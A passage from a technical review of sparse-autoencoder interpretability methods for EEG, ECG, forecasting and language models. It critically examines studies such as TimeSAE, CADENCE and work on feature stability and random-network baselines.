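If a feature represents alpha, its activity should also follow natural variation in alpha between recordings. To check this, Cao and colleagues took the quarter of features that responded most selectively to the removal of alpha, compared with five other bands, and dropped those that were unusually sensitive to missing electrodes. They paired each remaining feature with one that was active about as often, then correlated the activity of both with alpha's share of each recording's power.

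The selected features had an average absolute correlation of 0.143, against 0.101 for the controls, and theirs was higher in all 27 configurations. The difference is consistent, but the relationship is weak, since a correlation of 0.143 accounts for only about 2% of the variance. More surprisingly, the average signed correlation was −0.073, and it was negative in 23 configurations, so the selected features were on average slightly less active when alpha was strong.

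Competition between features may explain part of this. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps the two features with the highest scores, and A, B and C score 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5, so A and B are active. Removing alpha lowers A's score to 1.0 and doesn't change the others, so B and C are now active. C has responded to the loss of alpha although its own score never changed, and across ordinary recordings it would tend to be active when alpha is weak. If we named features by their response, we would call C an alpha feature. Cao and colleagues note that features could be replacing one another in this way. Comparing the scores before the selection step, with and without alpha, would show whether C's own score had changed.

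The selection also used full-strength filters, so it may have favoured features that react to large edits, which is the problem the matched experiment was meant to fix. Nobody has tested whether these particular features respond more to alpha when distortion is equal.

An EEG model can still use a rhythm such as alpha even if no single SAE feature can be accurately labelled with that rhythm. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) reports that linear probes could read frequency properties, including the power in the standard bands, from the activations of CBraMod and two other models, typically explaining 70 to 85% of their variance. The study then removed the directions associated with each of 63 EEG properties from the activations and measured how much worse the model did at tasks such as sleep staging. In 648 of 945 combinations of model, task and property,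 performance fell reliably and by more than it did after removing random directions.

### Restoring alpha by changing many features

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) changed groups of features instead. They fine-tuned SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM on data from 3,036 people to separate normal from abnormal recordings, then trained TopK SAEs on the fine-tuned models' activations. They ranked each SAE's features by how closely their directions matched a concept such as abnormality, age or medication. To steer an abnormal recording, they set the top features to their average strengths in normal recordings.

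A separate small network translated the steered activations back into a frequency spectrum. In SleepFM, changing 164 of 1,024 features weakened the excess slow waves, restored the missing alpha peak and brought the spectrum into the normal range. A clinician can check a spectrum more easily than a label. But setting every feature to its normal average would produce a roughly normal spectrum even if no individual feature were meaningful, and 164 features are 16% of the dictionary. The published example doesn't include a spectrum for 164 randomly chosen features, a comparison that would show how much the ranking contributed.

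Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues used random features as a control in their main test of specificity. They changed more and more features in ranked order and tracked two probes, one for the target concept and one for another concept. If the ranking is specific, the target probe should fail first, by a wider margin than when the features are changed in random order. Abnormality and age passed this test in SleepFM's later layers. In REVE, probes could easily detect abnormality, but the ranked features were no more selective than random ones. The researchers had to choose the concepts in advance, and they say that their method verifies concepts rather than discovering them.

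### Testing names on heartbeats

Electrocardiograms (ECGs) are well suited to testing feature names because their waves already have clinical names. In *CADENCE*, Duan, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 8,192 features on an ECG foundation model called CSFM and tested the feature descriptions more directly than clinicians' ratings can. A language model described each feature from the stretches of ECG that activated it most. For example, one description mentions a small upward notch just after the main spike of the heartbeat in one lead. Given only the description and new stretches of ECG, the language model then predicted how active the feature would be on each stretch.

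For 1,000 features, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.65, and 92% of the features scored above 0.3. A description paired with a different feature scored near zero, so the descriptions aren't vague enough to fit any feature. This is good evidence that they capture when the features are active, but the test covered the easier part of the dictionary. Only 2,991 of the 8,192 features qualified, and one rule excluded features spread across many leads after a pilot had shown that these accounted for most of the failures.

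Duan and colleagues also deleted features and compared the effect with that of deleting a random feature matched for both frequency and strength, a better control than most of the studies above used. Removing one feature lowered the score for left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, by 0.62, while removing the random feature changed almost nothing. A large drop was expected, because they had picked the feature that contributed most to that score. The score comes from a linear classifier on the averaged activations, and the SAE's decoder is also linear, so deleting the feature has to remove exactly its contribution. The experiment shows that one feature contributes a large share of the score, but it doesn't test whether the feature's description is correct.

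A single entry of a model's original activation vector sometimes matches a named measurement better than the best SAE feature does. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026) covers 450 SAEs on six ECG models, including CSFM, and 49 measurements such as heart rate and the width of the main spike. For each measurement, the benchmark selects the best single feature on training data and tests it on other patients. With dictionaries of 6,144 features, the average correlation was between 0.27 and 0.34, depending on the model, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for random dictionaries of the same size. The best single entry of the original activation vector did better than the best SAE feature in all six models, at 0.30 to 0.42, despite being chosen from only 768 entries.

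In *CADENCE*, by contrast, the best SAE features outperformed the best entries of CSFM's activation vector on diagnoses, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.78. The results may not conflict, because diagnoses are different targets from continuous measurements, and Duan and colleagues scored each recording by a feature's strongest activation anywhere in it, which suits brief events such as a single abnormal beat.

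In *ECG-InterpBench*, SAE features had an advantage for changing measurements rather than detecting them. Changing five SAE features could shift the linear readout of one measurement with less effect on unrelated readouts than changing five entries of the activation vector. This held in all five models that qualified for the comparison, but for only 5 to 15 of the 49 measurements in each.

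## TimeSAE: explaining a model without reading its activations

All the SAEs described so far need a model's hidden activations, which a company that sells forecasts through an API doesn't provide. In *TimeSAE* (ICML 2026), Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues train an SAE on the input series instead. It splits a series into features and rebuilds it from them, and training rewards rebuilt series on which the model gives the same answer as before. To test a feature, the researcher switches it off, rebuilds the series and runs the model again. (The MOMENT study also called *TimeSAE* is unrelated and does use activations.)

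A window of ETTh1 data in this study has seven variables and 96 hourly values of each, or 672 numbers, and the dictionary has 1.7 times as many features, about 1,140. The researchers also built a dataset called EliteLJ from videos of 386 long jumps in major men's finals. Each jump has 50 frames with 34 body coordinates, or 1,700 numbers, so a ratio of 1.6 gives 2,720 features. Only 270 jumps are in the training set, which seems too few to determine ten times as many features.

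TimeSAE's decoder also differs from those in the earlier studies, where each active feature adds its own fixed direction to the copy. It is a deep network with attention and convolutions, so a feature's contribution to the series can depend on which other features are active. Each feature is an entry in the code and has no fixed shape to plot.

### The training loss

Let $x$ be the series, $E$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $f$ the model to explain. The loss is

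$$L = \lVert x - g(E(x))\rVert_2^2 + \eta\lVert E(x)\rVert_0 + \lVert f(x) - f(g(E(x)))\rVert_2^2 + \alpha L_{\text{cc}} + \lambda L_{\text{cf}}.$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction error and a penalty on the number of active features. The main version uses JumpReLU, and another uses TopK. The next term compares the model's answers on the original and rebuilt series.

The consistency term, $L_{\text{cc}} = \mathbb{E}\lVert E(g(c')) - c'\rVert_2^2$, is meant to make the SAE reliable on unfamiliar series. During training, features from different series are combined into a new code $c'$, which the decoder $g$ turns into an artificial series. The term penalizes the encoder $E$ if it doesn't recover $c'$ from that series. For example, if one series has a morning rise and another has a dip at night, the SAE should recognize both features in an artificial series that contains them.

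The counterfactual term, $L_{\text{cf}}$, compares the model's outputs after the same change to a feature in two series. It rewards the SAE if these two outputs are more similar to each other than to the outputs after changes to other features. Similarity is the cosine between outputs. On EliteLJ, the model predicts only one number, the length of the jump, and the cosine between two single numbers is always 1 or −1, so the term has no useful gradient there.

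Only the same-prediction and counterfactual terms involve $f$. Without them, the SAE would learn the same dictionary for every model.

Both terms also need gradients through $f$, and so does the counterfactual search, which adjusts selected features until the model's output reaches a target. These gradients are easy to compute with downloaded weights, but an API such as TimeGPT's returns only forecasts. Oublal and colleagues describe their method as needing only queries and report results for TimeGPT, but they don't give a gradient-free version of the training. One could estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. At the ETTh1 settings, that would take 672 extra queries per series, or about 1.2 billion over 300 passes through 6,000 training series. Changing many values at once in random directions would take fewer queries but give noisier gradients. Training a copy of the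 model would avoid these queries, but the explanation would then partly describe the copy.

### The order-faithfulness theorem

*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) proposed order-faithfulness as a minimum requirement for an explanation. If an explanation ranks one concept's effect on the output above another's, the first concept's true causal effect should also be larger. The sizes of the effects don't have to be right, so an explainer that reports effects of 3, 2 and 1 would pass even if the true effects were 100, 2 and 1.

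Oublal and colleagues prove that TimeSAE preserves this order under two assumptions. First, the model's output must be nearly the same on a rebuilt series as on the original. Second, changing a feature must produce a series on which the model's output is close, on average, to its output on the true counterfactual. The true counterfactual is the series that would have existed if that concept alone had been different. If the errors are small enough, the larger true effect also gets the larger estimate.

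"Small enough" means that the total error is less than half the gap between the two effects. Suppose the true effects are 0.9 and 0.5, and each estimate can be off by 0.15. The first estimate is then at least 0.75 and the second is at most 0.65, so their order is correct. If each can be off by 0.25, the estimates could be 0.65 and 0.75, which would reverse the order.

The proof is valid given its assumptions, but the second one takes for granted most of what a reader would want to know. Nobody has the true counterfactual for real data. Gat and colleagues start from named concepts, such as the ambience in a restaurant review, and a causal graph that shows which other concepts to hold fixed. TimeSAE starts from unnamed features and has no such graph. If changing a concept means changing a feature and decoding, the estimate is correct by definition and the theorem adds nothing. If the concept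 is a real property, such as the height of the evening peak, the theorem assumes that changing the feature changes only that property.

The assumption can be checked on artificial data such as FreqShapes, whose series have upward or downward spikes every 10 or 17 steps. The classifier has to identify the combination of direction and spacing. Oublal and colleagues changed the shape, frequency and noise directly, then compared the effects on the classifier with those of changing TimeSAE's features. The rank correlation was 0.94, which is good, but a value below 1 means that some pairs were in the wrong order, so the theorem's condition can't have held for every pair.

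### Finding the important time steps

To compare TimeSAE with saliency and masking methods, Oublal and colleagues convert its features into a map of important time steps. One competitor, *TimeX++* (2024), trains a network to pick out the informative parts of a series and generate a realistic series that keeps the model's label. (A later extension, *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026), adds counterfactual explanations, but the comparison uses the 2024 version.)

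On FreqShapes, a map should highlight the spikes. On SeqComb-UV, another artificial dataset, it should highlight the two rising or falling stretches that determine the class. TimeSAE found these locations more accurately than the other methods. This test is useful because the correct locations are known, but it doesn't quite measure faithfulness. Two neighbouring spikes are enough to tell a 10-step period from a 17-step one, so a classifier might ignore the rest. A map that correctly showed this would score lower for leaving out the other spikes.

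The results on real data are harder to trust. The score is AUPRC, which is 1 when a map ranks all the truly important readings first. For all eight methods, on both the transformer classifier and forecaster, the score on PAM (movement-sensor recordings) is 1.05 times the score on ECG data, and the score on ETTh2 (electrical-equipment data) is 0.88 times the ECG score, both to within 0.001. Separate experiments would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, and it is unclear where they come from. The ETT data also has no independently known set of important readings to score a map against. It therefore seems best not to rely on this table to rank the methods.

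### The faithfulness score

The other main comparison uses a score based on switching off the features that matter most. If $c^-$ is the code without them, the score is

$$F_x = \lVert f(x) - f(g(c^-))\rVert_2^2.$$

Higher values are supposed to mean more faithful explanations.

| Dataset and model | TimeSAE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| ECG, transformer | 1.78 | 1.86 (CounTS) |
| PAM, transformer | 2.15 | 2.05 (CounTS) |
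| ETTh1, PatchTST | 2.12 | 1.90 (StartGrad) |
| ETTh2, PatchTST | 2.09 | 1.70 (TimeX++) |
| EliteLJ, DLinear | 1.86 | 1.89 (CounTS) |

TimeSAE has the best average rank, though CounTS scores higher on two of the five datasets. The comparison with CounTS is odd because CounTS is a forecaster designed to explain its own predictions, not another model's.

The formula compares the original series with a reconstruction that lacks some features, so it has the same baseline problem as ablations of hidden activations, and squaring makes the problem worse. If reconstructing the series moves a prediction by 1 and removing a feature moves it another 0.5 in the same direction, the score is 1.5² = 2.25. Measured from the full reconstruction, the score would be 0.5² = 0.25.

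Reconstruction error probably isn't the main reason for TimeSAE's high scores. When Oublal and colleagues tried different encoder and decoder designs on ETTh1, a simple fully connected network had the highest reconstruction error (0.039) and the lowest score (1.38), while the final design had an error of 0.016 and scored 2.12. If reconstruction error were driving the score, designs with more error should score higher. Calculating the score with no features removed would settle the question, since the result should be close to zero if reconstruction error contributes little.

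The score comes from *Listen to Interpret* (Parekh, Parekh and colleagues, 2022), which used a version without this problem to explain audio classifiers. That version subtracts the relevant components from the real recording, much as Liu and Xie's control subtracts a feature from the original activation. TimeSAE could similarly subtract $g(c) - g(c^-)$ from the original series, where $c$ is the full code. Parekh and colleagues warn that the removal can still leave artifacts that affect the model unpredictably.

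They also considered comparisons with saliency methods "significantly less meaningful", because those methods remove different things in different ways. The results also depend heavily on how much is removed. In their tests on environmental sounds, the median drop in the predicted class's probability rose from 0.002 to 0.113 as they lowered the relevance threshold and so removed more components. They therefore compared their method with removing randomly chosen components, which lowered the probability by less than 0.0001. Oublal and colleagues' faithfulness table has no such random baseline, and it compares TimeSAE with methods that have no features to switch off.

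The scale of the score is also unclear. Two lists of class probabilities can have a squared distance of at most 2, but TimeSAE scores 2.15 on PAM, a classification task. The calculation may use the classifier's raw outputs, which have no upper limit. In that case, a large score may partly reflect the size of those outputs.

### Transfer and ablations

Oublal and colleagues tested whether TimeSAE's explanations still work on different data by training it on ETTh1 and testing it on ETTh2. Both datasets contain hourly oil temperatures and electrical loads, but from different counties. TimeSAE's AUPRC fell from 0.741 to 0.641 and its faithfulness score from 2.12 to 2.09. For TimeX++, AUPRC fell from 0.714 to 0.622 and the faithfulness score from 1.75 to 1.70.

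TimeSAE stayed ahead on both measures, but its AUPRC and that of *TimeX++* both dropped by about 13%. Its lead after the transfer was only 0.019, less than the standard deviation for either method. Integrated gradients, which has no explainer to train, lost 7%. These results give little support to the idea that TimeSAE is especially robust, at least in locating important readings.

It is also unclear how much faithfulness is lost in transfer. The scores after transfer, 2.09 for TimeSAE and 1.70 for *TimeX++*, are identical to the ETTh2 scores in the main table, which aren't described as transfer results. If the main table describes explainers trained on ETTh2, transfer didn't change either method's score to two decimal places. Otherwise, the two tables may report the same experiment.

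Removing the counterfactual term from the loss lowered faithfulness on all five datasets in that test, and the full loss did best. This is some evidence that the term helps, but it is limited because the term trains features to have recognizable effects on the output, and the faithfulness score is higher when those effects are large. If EliteLJ was one of the five, the gain there also needs another explanation, since the cosine provides no training signal for the SAE on that dataset.

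A more informative comparison would be with an SAE trained without either of the terms that involve the model, so that it learned only the patterns in the data. If switching off that SAE's features changed the model's output about as much as switching off TimeSAE's, then TimeSAE's dictionary would depend little on the model, and the information about the model would come only from switching features off.

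### Explaining behaviour and explaining activations

Deleting a TimeSAE feature can still show whether the model depends on a pattern, even if the features come mostly from the data. Suppose electricity series have a daily and a weekly cycle, and a forecaster uses only the daily one. The SAE needs features for both cycles to rebuild the series. Deleting the weekly feature leaves the forecast unchanged, which shows that the model doesn't depend on that cycle. But the weekly feature exists because the cycle is in the data, so its presence in the dictionary isn't evidence that the forecaster uses it.

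Even a feature that strongly affects the forecast needn't correspond to anything inside the model. Let $a$ be yesterday's load at a given hour and $b$ the load at that hour a week ago. One forecaster adds them and divides by two. Another calculates $a - b$, halves it and adds $b$. Their forecasts are always the same, but only the second calculates $a - b$. TimeSAE would get the same outputs and gradients from both, so it couldn't distinguish them however well it was trained. An SAE trained on activations might find $a - b$ in the second forecaster.

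Conversely, a model can encode information that it doesn't use in its predictions, as Gat and colleagues stress. An SAE trained on activations may find such information, whereas TimeSAE works only from the model's output.

That is enough for many purposes. For example, a grid operator that buys forecasts from TimeGPT may want to know whether they depend on last night's peak, but can't examine the model's activations. Because TimeSAE doesn't need activations, it can also be used to compare very different models. On ETTh1 examples with a 48-hour history, TimeSAE's maps for Chronos, TimeGPT and a standard transformer emphasized the last hours, while its map for Informer also highlighted readings around hours 10 and 30. Once trained, TimeSAE produces an explanation in about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 2,500 milliseconds for integrated gradients.

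If the operator already has a pattern in mind, it would be simpler to edit the peak directly and request a new forecast, much as Cao and colleagues filtered alpha out of EEG recordings. An SAE is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to test.

TimeSAE isn't enough to show that a forecaster has an internal concept of a daily cycle, or to change the forecaster by editing that concept. Both require access to the network's internal activations, as in Liu and Xie's study of PatchTST on ETTh1.

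Access to a model's activations may help even when the goal is only to explain its behaviour. In Parekh and colleagues' test on environmental sounds, three explainers that used the classifier's hidden layers agreed with its top choice on 66 to 74% of recordings, while one that treated it as a black box agreed on 28%. The four methods differ in other ways, so access may not account for the whole gap. But when the weights are available, as with PatchTST or Chronos, there seems little reason to ignore the activations.

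## Whether the features are the model's own concepts

An SAE returns a dictionary for any set of activations, even if the network doesn't compute with anything like the resulting features. Suppose one feature in a forecaster's dictionary has the label "rising trend". To call this the forecaster's own concept, and not just a convenient description of its activations, we could ask for four things:

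- A new training run of the SAE finds the feature again.
- The feature depends on what the forecaster learned, so an untrained copy of the network wouldn't have it.
- The feature responds to rising trends of every kind and to nothing else.
- The forecaster uses the feature to produce its forecast.

A feature can meet some of these requirements but not others. For example, a forecasting model could represent trends without using them in its forecasts. Most of the evidence comes from language models, so how far it applies to time-series models is partly a matter of judgement.

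### One activation, two dictionaries

A forecaster might store the strength of a trend along the direction (1, 0) and the strength of a daily cycle along (0, 1). Suppose a series with both produces the activation (1.2, 1.6). A dictionary with those two directions represents it as 1.2 of trend plus 1.6 of cycle, while a dictionary with only the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents it as one feature with strength 2, because 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).

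Both reconstructions are exact, so the reconstruction error doesn't show which dictionary is right. The L1 penalty is 2.8 for the two separate features and 2 for the merged one, so it favors the wrong dictionary. A TopK autoencoder has a similar bias, since the merged feature takes up one of its $k$ places instead of two.

Merging adds reconstruction error when the proportions vary. For a series with the activation (1.6, 1.2), the merged feature's best strength is 1.92, which leaves a squared error of 0.31 but lowers the L1 sum by 0.88. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the merged feature gives the lower total loss, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the separate features do. So the dictionary depends on the penalty and on which patterns occur together in the data, as well as on the forecaster. Electricity series with growing demand nearly always have a daily cycle too, so a merged feature is quite likely.

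Artificial series might not reveal the merger. Suppose a researcher generates equal numbers of series with neither pattern, only the trend, only the cycle, and both. If the encoder scores activations along (0.6, 0.8), the feature's strengths are 0, 0.72, 1.28 and 2, respectively. These strengths correlate at 0.87 with the presence of the cycle and at 0.49 with the presence of the trend, so the feature would probably be labeled "seasonality". Deleting it would also damage the trend.

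*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with colours and shapes. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE might learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE might learn all nine combinations, so that a blue square needs only one active feature.

One way to test whether SAE features combine simpler concepts is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. In one experiment, the first SAE had 49,152 features and came from layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini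 picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so most features probably contain something that their named parts leave out.

Small dictionaries miss some features, so choosing one doesn't solve the problem. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and found 657 features in the larger one with no close counterpart in the smaller. On text that activated one of these, a feature for the phrase "make sure", the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. They conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. The choice of 2,048 features for PatchTST or 8,192 for Chronos may therefore have affected whether trend and seasonality appear as separate features.

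### Training the autoencoder again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on one feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions had the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

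The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia increased the number of matched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its cosine similarity with the feature matched to it in another SAE was only 0.10.

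The overlap fell when SAEs had more features or more active features, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier tests of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 had found an overlap above 90%. Mishra's SAEs for Chronos and Cao and colleagues' SAEs for EEG models use TopK. Retraining also changed many features of the clinical SAEs, so the problem isn't limited to text.

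Unstable features may matter less than one would expect from how many there are. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Most features reappeared in nearly all of the other SAEs, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

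Stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, carried most of the information GPT-2 needs to predict the next token. Unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5%, were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable ones still did less damage. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

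They also found that the unstable features of different SAEs span much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differ. This could easily happen with a daily cycle. A cycle with amplitude $A$ and a peak at angle $\varphi$ is

$$A\cos(\omega t - \varphi) = A\cos\varphi\,\cos\omega t + A\sin\varphi\,\sin\omega t.$$

Suppose a forecaster represents a daily cycle with amplitude $A$ and phase $\varphi$ by storing $A\cos\varphi$ and $A\sin\varphi$ as the two coordinates of a plane. Feature strengths can't be negative, so an SAE needs at least three directions to reach every point in that plane. One training run might learn directions for cycles that peak at midnight, 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., while another might learn directions for 4 a.m., noon and 8 p.m. The nearest directions from the two runs are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so a comparison that requires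 a cosine of at least 0.7 would find no shared features. Yet both dictionaries describe the same plane, and the plane seems a better candidate for the forecaster's concept than any of the six directions.

Requiring every feature to recur may therefore be too strict, and researchers could compare the planes or larger subspaces that groups of features span. They could also train several SAEs and keep only the features that recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary this way and trained it a little further, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. PatchTST is tiny compared with a language model, so training several SAEs on it should take little compute.

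### Features from untrained networks

A feature could recur in every run and still reflect the data rather than anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. A language model described 100 features from each SAE and used its descriptions to predict where the features were active.

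In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to around chance only when Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a word, which removed the consistent link between words and activations.

Part of the explanation may be that the input is already a mixture of sparse features. If $x = Dz$, where $z$ is sparse, a random matrix $W$ turns $x$ into $Wx = (WD)z$. This changes the features' directions but not their strengths, which are still given by $z$, so an SAE can still look for them.

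The trained and random networks did differ in how abstract their features were. Features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few words, while features from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range. Heap and colleagues argue only that a high average score for the descriptions isn't enough to show that SAEs succeed on trained models.

This concern is at least as serious for time series, where many of the usual labels are simple properties of the input. Even if the matrix that turns a patch's 16 values into 128 numbers is random, a linear probe can almost always recover those values exactly. It could therefore recover the slope exactly from an untrained PatchTST. An SAE feature might track the slope too, though less exactly. Liu and Xie report a correlation of 0.74 between one of their features and absolute slope, but this is hard to interpret without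 the corresponding correlation for a PatchTST with random weights.

For Chronos, the control would be to randomize the weights, train new SAEs and repeat the labelling. If a similar share of features still received labels, the labels would be weak evidence of what Chronos learned. A stricter version would count only features that respond to patterns longer than one token, such as a daily cycle regardless of its level and phase, because a random network seems less likely to produce those.

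Two comparisons on medical signals come fairly close to such a control. In Cao and colleagues' study, the image model showed some extra sensitivity to alpha without any EEG training. In Duan and Qiu's ECG benchmark, random dictionaries performed almost as well as trained ones, but the network itself was still trained, so the benchmark tests what the SAE adds rather than what the network learned.

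### Responding to every case of a property

The matched edits of EEG recordings tested whether features respond more to one rhythm than to another. A feature can do well on such a test and still be inactive on most inputs that have the property in its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured how often this happens. It defines sensitivity as the share of relevant inputs on which a feature is active, whereas Cao and colleagues use the word for any response to an edit.

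For each feature, a language model was given 15 passages that activated the feature and asked to write ten more of the same kind. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new passages that activate the feature. The model was not given a description of the feature, so a bad description could not lower the score.

Tian, Tian and Hu applied this test to an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (2%) had 0.2 or less. These shares seem small, but the real ones may be higher because the test excluded rare features and those that failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed almost four fifths of the features sampled.

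The low scores don't seem to come from bad test passages. When people compared the original examples with 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a feature, they rated 79% of those passages indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% for passages that had activated the feature. Tian and colleagues also found that wider dictionaries had lower average sensitivity in all seven types of SAE they tested.

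One known cause of such gaps is that a specific feature takes over from a general one. SAEs are trained to activate few features at once, so an SAE with one feature for mathematics and another for algebra activates only the algebra feature on a page of algebra. A forecaster's SAE could develop the same gap if it had one feature for rising values and another for the steep rise in electricity load before breakfast. The general feature might then be inactive every morning. Deleting it would leave the morning forecasts unchanged, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use rising trends at that time of day.

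Gaps in what a feature responds to should be easier to find with time series than with text, because researchers can make the test variants without a language model. They can take a window with a rising trend, change its slope, level, noise and time of day in small steps, and record where the feature stops responding.

### Treating neighbouring time steps as independent

Some of these faults may come from what the SAE assumes about time. Lubana and colleagues point out that minimizing an SAE's loss amounts to finding the most probable code under a particular prior, which is an assumption about the codes made before looking at the data. The penalty is a sum over positions, so the prior is a product:

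$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)},$$

where $z_t$ is the code at position $t$ and $R$ is the penalty, such as the L1 sum. Under a product like this, knowing one code gives no information about the next.

Suppose a series stays in the same state for ten patches. A feature that is active with strength 1 throughout adds 10 to the L1 sum. Ten different features, each active on one patch with strength 1, also add 10, so the penalty does not favor the lasting feature.

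This argument is easy to overstate, because the encoder is a fixed function and gives identical activations identical codes whatever the prior. The assumption matters mainly when neighbouring activations differ slightly and several codes fit about equally well.

In language models, the assumption that activations at different positions are independent is clearly wrong. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the previous 500 positions can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. Describing the activations also takes more dimensions later in a text, whereas a TopK autoencoder allows the same number of active features at every position. Time-series models can violate the assumption by design, since neighbouring patches in PatchTST share half their values.

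An alternative called Temporal SAE uses an attention layer to predict part of each activation from earlier ones, and an ordinary sparse encoder to describe the rest. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK autoencoder. The predicted part made up about 80% of the activation's size but explained only 17% of the variance, compared with 66% for the rest. Much of the predicted part is therefore probably an offset that barely changes.

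In a forecasting model, trends and daily cycles would end up largely in the predictable part of this split, because they are what the past predicts. The sparsity penalty applies only to the new part, so training wouldn't push the patterns that people most want to name into a few features. However, attention can look back a whole day, so this design could recognize a daily cycle better than Liu and Xie's penalty on changes between neighbouring patches.

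A method with nearly the same name, by Bhalla and colleagues, smooths only some of its features. It trains these slow features to reconstruct as much of the activations as they can by themselves, while the others fill in the details. On exam questions, the slow features grouped words by subject and by question, while the rest grouped them by part of speech. A standard SAE's features grouped them mostly by part of speech.

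A time-series version might separate a lasting state, such as a heatwave, from a short event, such as a spike. But the training also rewards slow features for differing between texts. In data from electricity meters, a feature could meet this objective by identifying the meter, which wouldn't help much in explaining the forecast.

### Looking at single neurons again

People turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata attributes this to a V-shaped outline in both, and the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces.

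In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that, with newer AI tools, about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons are now estimated to have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of the larger and newer Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and found one main function for about 90% of the poles and two related functions for about 7%.

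With 500 neurons, sampling error is only about 4 percentage points either way, so the main uncertainty is what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several of the examples still mix concepts. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important update but notes that the figures behind the rise from 1.7% to 90% aren't directly comparable.

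In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that depends less on judging what features mean. They found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward blocks are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's, and used these neurons to trace how the model arrives at an output.

Neurons have an advantage over dictionary features as candidates for the model's own units. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward block acts on each neuron separately, so neurons are part of the model's computation. Finding them doesn't require training a dictionary, so they don't depend on a dictionary's random seed, penalty or size. Deleting a neuron also introduces no reconstruction error.

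Neurons in small forecasters would be easy to inspect. Yıldırım's PatchTST models for the ETT data have only 32 neurons in their single feed-forward block, so one person could plot in an afternoon what activates each of them. In Duan and Qiu's benchmark, the best single entry of an ECG model's activation vector matched heartbeat measurements better than the best SAE feature did. However, those entries may not be feed-forward neurons, and the findings from large language models may not carry over to networks as small as Yıldırım's.

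### Using features to suggest patterns

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs without claiming that SAE features are the model's true units. They argue that SAEs are strong at discovering concepts people don't already know, but relatively weak at acting on known ones.

The negative results that Peng and colleagues review all start from a known concept. One evaluation used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. A classifier trained on SAE features did no better than one trained directly on the language model's activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. In another evaluation, with 500 concepts, prompting the model worked better than SAEs for both detecting concepts and steering the model. Peng and colleagues find the detection results unsurprising, because the SAE's code can't contain more information than the activation it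 comes from.

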